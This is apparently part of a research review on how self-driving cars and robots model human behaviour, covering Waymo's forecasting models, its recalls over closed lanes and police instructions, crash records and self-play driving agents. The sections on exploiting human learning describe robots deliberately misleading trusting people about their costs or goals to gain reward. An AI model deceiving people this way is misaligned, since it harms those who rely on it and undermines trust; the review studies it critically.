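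Twenty people drove a simulator alongside three versions of the car: the leader-follower planner, the same planner with noise, and the two-layer planner. They met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for 180 trials per person. All three versions slowed people down at first, but only the two-layer planner still did so at the end. Across the trials, it slowed drivers significantly more than either of the other two in both settings (p < 0.001). It also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway.

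Participants found the two-layer car harder to predict and said they changed their driving more because of it. The car was not rewarded for being unpredictable, so its unpredictability seems to have come from planning around what people would learn. Random noise did not have the same effect.

This is better evidence than the drone study because the three versions pursued the same reward and every participant met all of them. But the study had only 20 participants, mostly young, who used a simple simulator in sessions too short to show what they would have learned over months. The statistical tests again used trials rather than people as the unit of analysis.

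### When it pays to mislead someone who trusts the robot

A robot can use people's beliefs by keeping them uncertain or by making them believe something false. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) worked out when misleading people is a robot's best policy, using an example in which a robot and a person set a table.

In each of two rounds, either the robot or the person can bring up to two plates to the table. Both gain 1 point for every plate on the table at the end. For carrying $n$ plates in a round, the robot loses $0.2n^2$ points and the person loses $0.25n^2$. The person does not know the robot's penalty. If the robot brings two plates in both rounds, the table has four, so the robot gets 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 points and the person gets 4.

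Now suppose the robot brings only one plate and then stops. A second plate would have been worth 1 point to it and would have tripled its extra effort, so a robot acting straightforwardly would stop at one only if its cost factor were between 1/3 and 1. A person who trusts the robot to act straightforwardly estimates the factor at 2/3, when it is really 0.2, and brings two plates in the second round. The table ends up with three plates, the robot gets 2.8 points and the person gets 2. The robot has gained 0.4 points and the person has lost 2.

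Losey and Sadigh compare this trusting person with a rational one, who realises that the robot may be acting to influence people. They also vary what the person knows beforehand.

| Person | Prior knowledge of the robot's cost | Robot's best plan | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Vague | 1 plate, then 0 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | Vague | 1 plate, then 0 | 2.8 | 2 |
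| Trusting | Confident that it is low | 1 plate, then 0 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | Confident that it is low | 2 plates, then 2 | 2.4 | 4 |

Only the combination in the last row prevents the exploitation. A suspicious person who doesn't know how hard carrying is for the robot can't rule out that it really is struggling, and a well-informed person who takes the robot's behaviour at face value lets one misleading action override what they knew.

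Misleading someone does not always harm them. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the person that it gave little weight to the goal and that they should take over. Both did better than when the robot pushed straightforwardly.

Ten people then worked with a virtual robot to keep a pendulum upright. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person more involved. Participants worked harder with the second version, and the pendulum stayed up less of the time. They felt they understood both robots about equally well, but they wrongly concluded that the second robot's goal was not to keep the pendulum upright. Losey and Sadigh think such behaviour could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient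 with too little to do. That use is reasonable if the patient has agreed to it, but the participants' confidence in their mistaken view suggests that people may not notice when a robot misleads them.

### Drivers and pedestrians who exploit cautious cars

On real roads, the better-documented worry is that people will take advantage of self-driving cars. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that bored pedestrians would pretend to step off the kerb in front of driverless cars, which could not retaliate. An Austin driver quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* says she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop.

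*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for this pattern in Waymo's recordings of real traffic. It found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of human drivers. The difference remained among cases with similar traffic speeds. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9% of cases against 14%).

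Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will not challenge them, or they may have judged, without thinking much about it, that a car that brakes reliably is safer to cut in front of. Speed is another possible explanation. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo were typically about 7 kilometres per hour faster than it was, compared with about 4 in the other cases, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. The recordings also do not follow the same drivers over time, so they cannot show that anyone learned to do this.

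Experiments suggest that what people have heard about an automated car affects how they drive around it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found no change in people's overtaking when the oncoming car was automated. It also points out that in two studies where drivers did accept shorter gaps, the researchers had told them how the automated car would behave. Studies that gave participants no such information found no significant difference.

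Pedestrians seem to reason similarly. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) had 36 people deliver pizzas in virtual reality and paid them a small amount for crossing the street. Participants jaywalked more often in front of automated cars, largely because the risk was lower, not because the cars were automated. Traffic rules and their enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of any vehicle.

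### Who gains when both sides learn

In the laboratory, people adapted to a planner that assumed they would never change, and this protected them from its influence within about a dozen encounters in each setting. But adaptation also gives an advantage to machines that can predict it. The three cars in the 2025 driving study had the same reward, and only the one that modelled people's learning kept its influence. A developer who compared the cars on reward over many encounters would choose that one, even without intending to manage anyone's beliefs.

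Learning can even make a person vulnerable. The trusting person in the plate example loses out by drawing conclusions from what the robot does. When Losey and Sadigh simulated people who never changed their view of the robot, misleading them wasted effort and could leave the robot worse off than acting straightforwardly. In their example, what the person knew about the robot before the encounter was part of their protection. Drivers can get this knowledge from each other or from rules that a company publishes, and because a fleet's cars run much the same software, one driver's experience is useful to the rest.

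The same knowledge also lets people exploit a cautious car. In a simple calculation by Şahin and colleagues, stepping out in front of a car is worthwhile only if the pedestrian is more than 99.8% sure that it will yield. A car that was slightly harder to predict would remove that certainty. Belief management could therefore appeal to a company that only wants its cars to get through traffic. Enforcing the rules against jaywalking would address the same problem without making anyone unsure whether a car will stop.

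The planners in these studies dealt with one person at a time, and Sagheb and colleagues say the calculation becomes intractable as people are added, which is a practical obstacle for now. A fleet could still adapt to what people expect of it on average, and its engineers can arrange this without giving the cars any model of beliefs.

Waymo has already changed how its cars behave towards other road users. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company has tried to make the cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told her that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. One pedestrian noticed the difference when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He correctly guessed that the company had made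 the software more aggressive.

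## Waymo's robotaxis: prediction at scale and its failures

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, with 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These cars deal with people on public roads every day, so they show what models of human behavior can do outside a simulator. They crash much less often than human drivers, but Waymo recalled the whole fleet that November, partly because the cars did not reliably obey police officers directing traffic.

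### Predicting movement like text

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes one of Waymo's forecasting models. The design is a few years old, but it shows clearly how a machine can learn to predict people from recordings alone. A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, and MotionLM predicts movement in the same way.

It divides the future into half-second steps. At each step, a road user makes one of 169 possible moves, which combine 13 options along each of two axes. The middle option repeats the previous step's motion, and the others mean speeding up, slowing down or turning by various amounts. An eight-second forecast is therefore 16 tokens for each road user. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov made the same comparison in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. He said sequences of road users' movements resemble sentences, because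 each step has to follow smoothly from the last and also depends on the context of the whole scene.

The network first processes the road layout, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements, which together make up the scene $S$. It then generates the future one step at a time:

$$p(a_{1:T}^{1}, \ldots, a_{1:T}^{N} \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid a_{<t}^{1}, \ldots, a_{<t}^{N}, S)$$

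Here $a_t^n$ is the move that road user $n$ makes at step $t$. Each move depends on the scene and on all earlier moves by any road user. The system draws a move for each road user, adds those moves to the record and goes on to the next step. It repeats the whole process many times and groups the results into a few typical futures, each with a probability.

Training on logged driving adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns higher probability to the moves people made. Nobody has to label the data with what those people were thinking. The public dataset that Seff and colleagues used contains about 570 hours of driving.

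Predicting everyone together matters most when people compete for the same space. Suppose that in recordings of the on-ramp merge, the van goes first 60% of the time and the merging car goes first 40%. A forecaster that treats the two vehicles separately gets both percentages right, but it gives a 24% chance that both will go and a 24% chance that both will wait. A joint forecaster can learn that neither happens. When it was published, MotionLM ranked first on the leaderboard for predicting interacting road users in Waymo's dataset.

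The same network can forecast reactions to the car's own moves. If engineers fix the merging car's tokens so that it moves over, the network generates the van's tokens step by step, and the van reacts only to what the car has already done. This amounts to a level 3 model learned entirely from recordings. But the recordings contain only the merges that people chose to make. If those people mostly moved over after the other driver had started to leave room, the network could overestimate how readily a van driver will yield to a car that moves over without waiting for room.

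The Berkeley planner predicted the van's reaction from five hand-written features and the assumption that its driver had aims. MotionLM's design doesn't explicitly represent a driver's aims, attention or temperament. The network may well have learned something like them, because a driver who has been drifting in the lane is likely to keep drifting, but that knowledge would be spread across the network's weights.

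A model can also predict what people do and still drive badly. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides, Vanhoucke warns that models trained on an incomplete objective can behave undesirably or even dangerously. In his examples, a model trained only to predict the next token drove too close to a pedestrian and to the vehicle in front. After Waymo's researchers trained it further on rankings of its own outputs, it yielded to the pedestrian and stopped in a more human way. This second stage adds a judgement about which human behaviour to reproduce.

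### What improves with scale

A forecaster that learns about people from recordings should improve with more recordings. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They used models of the same general kind as MotionLM and 500,000 hours of driving, almost 900 times as much as the public dataset.

They found that performance improved as a power law of the computing used in training, as it does in language models. In a power law, each tenfold increase in computing $C$ reduces the error $L$ by the same proportion:

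$$L(C) \approx k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times the computing would cut the error by about 11%, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining error by 11% again. The error falls predictably, but each further reduction takes more computing than the last.

Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional computing between a bigger model and more data. As computing increased, the best model size grew about 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. If computing is proportional to model size multiplied by data, ten times the computing should go to a model about 4 times as large, trained on about 2.5 times as much driving. A car's onboard computer limits the size of the model it can run, so they also tested small models that generated many futures and grouped them. These could compete with larger models up to a point, beyond which the larger model performed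 better with the same computing.

Closed-loop driving also improved with scale. This was not guaranteed, since the nuPlan competition showed that planners can accurately predict a recorded human's path and still drive badly. The result is good evidence that, at least in simulation, a system can drive better by learning to predict road users better. It comes from a company studying data that outsiders do not have, so it is hard for anyone else to repeat.

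The study provides much less evidence about rare situations, because they hardly affect an average. Suppose police hold back traffic on a freeway for one minute in every 10,000 hours of driving. The 500,000 hours would then contain 50 such minutes, and a model that predicted all of them badly would have almost the same average error as one that predicted them well. This is a strong example of Markkula and Dogar's warning that average accuracy cannot show whether a model of human behavior is good enough.

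### What Waymo has published about its current cars

The current cars use a few large models instead of many specialised ones. Waymo explained in August 2026 that it made this change so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", would determine what was relevant. A component called the "World Decoder" both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Large "teacher" models train smaller "student" models that run more efficiently on the car. A slower model trained with Google's Gemini gives the driving system hints about unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a police officer using hand signals at a collision.

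Another model, the Critic, looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks for traffic violations and danger, and for uncomfortable braking and jerky turns. Engineers use its findings and feedback from riders and local people to retrain the driving models. So people's reactions can change how the cars drive even if no component on the car represents those reactions.

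None of the ten lessons in the August account explains how Waymo made its cars more assertive. Bindley's reporting gives some idea of the difficulty. One San Francisco resident told her that she rolls through stop signs when it is safe, and did not want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stopped completely on an empty street. But she did not entirely trust a Waymo to judge when rolling through would be safe. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to stop fully. Human driving includes many rolling stops, so someone has to decide which human habits a system that learns from it should keep.

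### A model of a careful driver

Waymo also uses models of human drivers to judge its cars. Ordinary crash statistics compare the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. To work out whether a careful driver would have avoided a particular crash, the company needs a model of how such a driver behaves.

Waymo's established model predicts when a "non-impaired" driver with "eyes on the conflict" (NIEON) would react to a threat. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a fuller model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD also represents what the driver believes about the situation, how they deal with uncertainty about other people's intentions, and whether they brake, swerve or do both. It can show how a competent driver would have stayed out of a dangerous situation. Because it runs automatically, Waymo could apply it to thousands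 of scenarios.

The psychology behind both models is the idea that people drive so as to minimise surprise. ReD uses a version called active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which a person acts both to get the outcomes they prefer and to become less uncertain. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, set out a model that closely matches Waymo's description. Arkady Zgonnikov of Delft worked on both, so it is probably ReD or a close relative. The modelled driver goes through five steps:

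1. Observe the scene and update a set of guesses about where other vehicles are and how they are moving.
2. Generate several possible sequences of steering and acceleration.
3. Predict what would follow from each one, expecting other drivers to keep their current speed and steering and to obey traffic norms such as giving way.
4. Score each sequence by how well its outcomes match the driver's preferences and by how much uncertainty it would remove, then pick the best.
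5. Switch to that sequence only if enough surprise has built up against the current plan.

The last step gives the model a realistic reaction time. Surprise accumulates according to

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ measures how far the current plan's expected outcomes fall short of the best possible ones, and $\lambda$ sets how fast surprise builds. Suppose the driver updates ten times a second, $\lambda$ is 1 and the threshold is 10. A mild threat with a shortfall of 1 would take a full second to change the plan, while a severe one with a shortfall of 5 would take 0.2 seconds.

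Schumann and colleagues ran the model 128 times in each of two scenarios. In one, the modelled driver has priority at an intersection, and in half the runs the other driver ignores a give-way sign. The modelled driver at first expects the other driver to yield. As the other driver would have to brake harder and harder to do so, the modelled driver stops relying on this and brakes. In some runs the modelled driver brakes too late and the cars collide. A model of a competent person has to include such failures, because a driver who never trusted anyone to give way would hardly be able to cross an intersection.

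They then used the same quantities to estimate the driver's emotions. They estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the driver felt from the difference between how well things were going and how well the driver had expected them to go, and arousal from uncertainty about whether a collision was coming. When an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane, the model's estimate of arousal rises and the estimated feeling turns negative until the danger has passed. This evidence is tentative because Schumann and colleagues compared these patterns with reports from similar situations rather than measuring drivers' emotions directly. Waymo does not describe emotion as part of ReD. But extending a model of braking into a rough model of alarm took only a few extra equations, which suggests that a detailed human model built for one purpose can be extended to others quite easily.

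ReD is the richest human model Waymo has described, and its stated use is to assess how well the cars avoid crashes. Because such tests cover only crash avoidance, a car could match ReD in all of them and still drive around a police roadblock.

### Closed lanes and police instructions

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes well before November. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, lists six occasions in April when they drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

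Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The software update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, give those zones more priority and slow down when they might be in one. It also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every affected car had the update by 29 June.

The problem came back. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

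The incident that attracted the most attention happened on 6 November on Interstate 280, near San Francisco. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic to clear debris, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. A Waymo reached the stopped cars and edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, then hesitated. Officers moved their cars to block it, one of them swerving into the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to the queue. The Highway Patrol told reporters it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

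On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department's spokesperson called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that the department also cited the traffic break. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide on 18 November.

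The next day Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents, but at the end of November it was still working on a fix and keeping its cars off freeways. The other covers intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, because the cars did not always stay stopped when police signalled them to. Waymo had updated the software for that problem before it filed the recall.

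In similar earlier failures, the car stopped correctly but set off too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but moved again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In a publication by the Police Executive Research Forum, a San Francisco police official named Jones describes motorcycle officers stopping cars at an intersection to let a motorcade through. A Waymo stopped, then drove around an officer and into the motorcade's lane.

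The cars had evidently detected something that required them to stop. They may have treated it as a temporary obstruction they could pass once there was room, when it was an instruction that lasted until someone lifted it. A car can easily avoid an officer standing still next to a clear lane, but a driver who understands why the officer is there knows to stay out of that lane.

This probably explains why a traffic break is hard for a system that learns mostly from movement. Hogan recalls that when he first saw one in California, he did not know what it was. He stayed behind the patrol car because he inferred that an officer swerving across the lanes with lights flashing probably did not want anyone to pass. Theory of mind is supposed to allow roughly this kind of inference about purpose in situations that the training data barely covers.

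### The crash record

Waymo publishes the crash record of its driverless cars, which had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The table shows injury crashes by type. The expected numbers are what average human drivers would have had.

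| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a vehicle alongside | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo made this comparison itself, but its crash counts come from federally required reports. It adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to police, which makes its cars look somewhat better. It did not make this second adjustment for serious injuries, where the difference is larger, and it could not adjust any of the figures for time of day.

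*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. The researchers read descriptions of the crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to police. Waymo's driverless cars had such crashes 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. The difference is smaller than in the other comparison, but Teoh and colleagues counted a different set of crashes, including minor ones. Both comparisons suggest a large improvement on the average driver.

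Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, while other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often. This helps explain the last row of the table. A car can avoid most crashes by watching the road constantly and keeping its distance, but it has less control over whether the driver behind is paying attention or expects it to stop. Some of the remaining crashes may depend on how well people can predict the car.

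### Avoiding people without understanding them

A self-driving car can have a low crash rate and still misread a police officer, because avoiding people and obeying them require different knowledge. To avoid hitting someone, the car mainly needs to know where that person might be over the next few seconds, which forecasters learn from huge amounts of ordinary driving. To obey someone, it has to know what a gesture means, whether the person has the authority to make it, and when it stops applying. A police officer and a person hailing a taxi may both stand in the road with an arm raised and be about to move in the same way, so a forecast of their movement may not show which one the car should obey.

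The crash record also could not have revealed the November problems, because the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. The lack of collisions is only weak reassurance. If one in ten entries into a closed lane ended in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of seeing none in eleven. Road workers are in a closed lane because they trust drivers to stay out of it, so a car that is very good at avoiding people can still make their job more dangerous.

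These failures don't cancel the safety benefit. At the average human crash rate, the same miles would have produced about 840 more injury crashes. Someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis on city streets should probably give that difference more weight than a traffic break that ended with the car back in its lane. California's response was reasonably proportionate, since it restricted the cars on freeways but let them keep driving elsewhere.

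Waymo's record suggests that a narrow agent can drive more safely than the average driver while missing things that almost any adult would understand. These gaps give engineers a reason to add that understanding. Before the November recall, Waymo was already using a model with much broader knowledge to help with hand signals, although it acknowledged that such models are too slow to control the car directly.

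### What outsiders cannot know about the planner

Waymo's publications show what its cars could be doing, but not what they do in a particular encounter. MotionLM can forecast how a driver would respond to the car's own move, and the World Decoder handles both prediction and planning. Outsiders do not know whether the deployed planner compares its options by the reactions it predicts, as the Berkeley planner did, or has learned to merge well without making that comparison. The two kinds of planner could look the same to other drivers. One that makes the comparison would meet the test of intent described earlier, but one that merges well without it might not.

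The software's objectives are also private, so nobody outside the company can see how it weighs a short delay for its passenger against hard braking by someone else, or which setting changed when the cars became more assertive. It is unclear whether the system estimates the temperament of individual drivers, or whether it keeps any such estimate after the encounter.

Waymo's filings with NHTSA are the best outside evidence on these questions because they must describe the defect. But even in the filing on the construction-zone recall, Waymo joins two causes with "and/or". The cars that drove between the cones may not have recognised a construction zone, or they may have recognised it and given something else more weight. A car that edges towards a gap beside a patrol car could be making either mistake, and a better model of the officer would fix only one of them.

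## Agents trained by self-play without data about people

Waymo's forecasters learned about people from recordings of human driving, but researchers at Apple trained a driving agent without any such recordings. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, where every road user is a copy of the same agent and the copies learn by interacting with one another (self-play).

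### A simulator full of copies

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors. In each world, up to 150 road users start at random places on a map and have to reach a destination. One neural network controls all of them, including the trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. About three times a second, it takes in the nearby road layout and the position, speed and size of up to 20 other road users, then outputs a change in the vehicle's acceleration and steering. It receives no information about where the others are going.

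The network learns by trial and error which choices earn reward. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The computing costs less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total.

If every copy drove carefully, the network would learn to deal only with careful drivers. GIGAFLOW therefore gives each road user its own randomly chosen reward weights. For example, the reward for a collision at speed $v$ is

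$$R_{collision} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,|v|)$$

where $\alpha$ is anywhere from 0 to 3. Reaching the destination earns 1 point. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most cautious driver 4. Other weights determine how much a driver loses by running a red light, braking hard or driving against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it is controlling but nobody else's, so it has to cope with drivers whose style it does not know.

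The researchers also added two human failings by hand. Up to 5% of the road users sometimes stop seeing other vehicles, as a distracted driver might, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason.

The vehicles learned to deal with others late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After a billion training steps, the vehicles could drive forwards without crashing but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, all of them reliably got through.

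### Benchmark results

The researchers tested one trained network on three outside benchmarks without training it on any of them.

| Benchmark | What controlled the other cars | GIGAFLOW | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14, reactive (score) | IDM | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA Longest6 (score) | Hand-written rules and staged events | 92 | 83 |
| Waymax (collision rate) | IDM, along paths that people had driven | 0.43% | 4.59% |

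The paper describes the recorded scenarios as driving "amidst human drivers", which overstates the role of human behavior. The table shows that in nuPlan and Waymax, the recordings supplied the starting positions, and the IDM formula decided when the other cars sped up or braked. The results are good evidence that self-play can produce a capable driver, but they provide little evidence of how that driver would handle people.

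The same goes for the most striking number, an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents. In that test, every other driver was a copy of the agent with its weights set for caution. The simulator also leaves out most of the perception problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended large-scale self-play to agents that drive from images.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also measured how closely the network's driving resembled recorded human driving. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the human recordings and 0.66 for the best model trained on human data. These gaps are larger than they look, because vehicles that never moved scored 0.50. The network did particularly badly on speed.

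### What the network has learned about other drivers

GIGAFLOW has no separate component that forecasts what people will do. But the nuPlan benchmark requires a planned path, so the software briefly simulates the whole scene, with the same network driving every vehicle, to produce one. In that case the software does have an explicit model of people, which treats everyone else as a copy of the network.

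The network has also learned to respond to other drivers. In one test, it turned left when an oncoming car yielded, and it waited when the car kept coming. During training, the other drivers reacted to its moves, so it has probably learned something about those reactions too (level 3). It has learned much less at level 2, because it takes in only the current moment and has no memory, so it cannot build up evidence, as the Berkeley probing car did, that a particular driver is distracted.

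An agent trained by self-play is better described as having a model of goal-seeking drivers that happens to fit people than as having a model of people. Its assumption that other drivers want to get somewhere and avoid crashing comes from the reward. Swamy and colleagues found that a similar assumption was enough for a car to predict that a driver would make room. The model should work where people want roughly what the reward describes, and fail where they follow a rule that the reward leaves out.

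In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found failures of this kind when they trained a similar system on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome in only one encounter.

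The reward included no penalty for crossing that line. Copies of one agent can use any rule for who goes first, as long as they all use the same one. In the on-ramp merge, one set of copies might learn that the merging car goes first, and another that the van does. Each set would merge safely among themselves, but a merging car from the first set might hit a van from the second. The same could happen with a human driver, who may also follow a different rule.

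The Tartu network was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, had far less training and did much worse on CARLA, so its failures do not show that GIGAFLOW would fail in the same way. Still, more training among copies of itself gives an agent no obvious reason to prefer the human rule over another that works as well.

### A kitchen where copies cooperate and people do not fit in

The clearest evidence about people comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it, and both receive the same points.

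The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of the recordings, and then trained an agent to cook with this imitator. A second imitator, trained on the other half, took the place of a person during testing. The comparison agents used no human data and trained either with copies of themselves or within a population of other agents.

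The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. Each of sixty people then played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator did better than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and by population training (p < 0.01).

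Carroll and colleagues also used the agents' own policies to predict what the human players would do. The self-play agents' policies predicted people poorly, while the imitators' policies did reasonably well. At least in this game, a self-play agent's implicit model of its partner was a bad model of a person.

One kitchen was a ring in which the cooks had to avoid blocking each other. For any given part of the task, self-play agents usually expected the cooks to move in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person went the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave in.

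Self-play had already beaten experts at games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues attribute its weakness here to the difference between competing and cooperating. Wrongly expecting perfect play can be harmless against an opponent, but it leads to worse results with a partner. Suppose an agent plans for a perfect opponent and chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent might get 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner might choose a move worth 8 points if the partner does its part. If the partner does something else, both might get 1.

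Agents can also learn to work with people without human data. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with many self-play partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of them. When paired with people, it scored higher than both self-play agents and agents trained with a model that imitated humans. Varied partners can evidently replace some knowledge of people, and GIGAFLOW's random weights rely on the same idea.

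But the training partners also have to cover the preferences people might have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. None of its training partners had avoided onions, because doing so earned no extra points.

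Later work has mostly looked for better kinds of variety in training partners. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with a partner that plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. The self-play agent put no onions in the pot either, so no soup was made. An agent trained with PopGen's more varied partners put in about five onions per game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found in a study with 40 people that training with varied, imperfect partners also helped agents work with humans.

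### Adding half an hour of human driving

Driving falls between these cases, since drivers have their own destinations but all want to avoid a crash. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested how much a little human data would help. They trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained new agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitator:

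$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{task} + \lambda \sum_a \tau(a)\,\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Training adjusts the agent to reduce $L$. $L_{task}$ is the ordinary self-play objective, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the imitator would take action $a$, and $\pi(a)$ is the agent's probability. Suppose the imitator brakes 90% of the time when a car cuts in. The sum is 0 for an agent that also brakes 90% of the time, 0.37 for one that brakes half the time and 1.76 for one that brakes 10% of the time. The main results used a $\lambda$ of only 0.06, so an agent could still depart from human habits when it gained enough by doing so.

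The researchers compared collision rates when copies drove all the cars with rates when a single agent drove among replayed recordings of people.

| Training | 200 training scenes: copies | 200 training scenes: replayed people | 10,000 new scenes: copies | 10,000 new scenes: replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 4.0% | 24.2% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human data | 3.0% | 10.1% | 6.4% | 14.7% |

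Replayed drivers do not react to either kind of agent, so comparing the two kinds is more informative than comparing how an agent drives among copies with how it drives among recorded people. The agents trained with human data kept more distance from other cars, and their driving fitted better with what the recorded drivers did next.

In a larger follow-up study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) increased training from 140 million steps to 20 billion. Agents trained by self-play alone collided in only 2.7% of scenes with replayed recordings of people. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the simulator, the reward and the choice of test car also changed, but much of the earlier problem seems to have come from too little training or a poor setup.

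Human data still helped. Adding thirty minutes of it cut the rate of collisions that were the agent's fault from 2.1% to 0.7%, while a model that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%. With three hours of data, 2.0% of at-fault collisions happened above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for self-play alone. Thirty hours of data brought no further reduction in at-fault collisions. So little data is probably enough because the agent learns to drive through self-play, and needs the recordings only to learn to choose the human way of doing things over others that work equally well among copies of itself.

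Cornelisse and colleagues also point out that GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving. Engineers who adjust a reward until the cars drive sensibly are supplying knowledge of human driving, even if they use no recordings.

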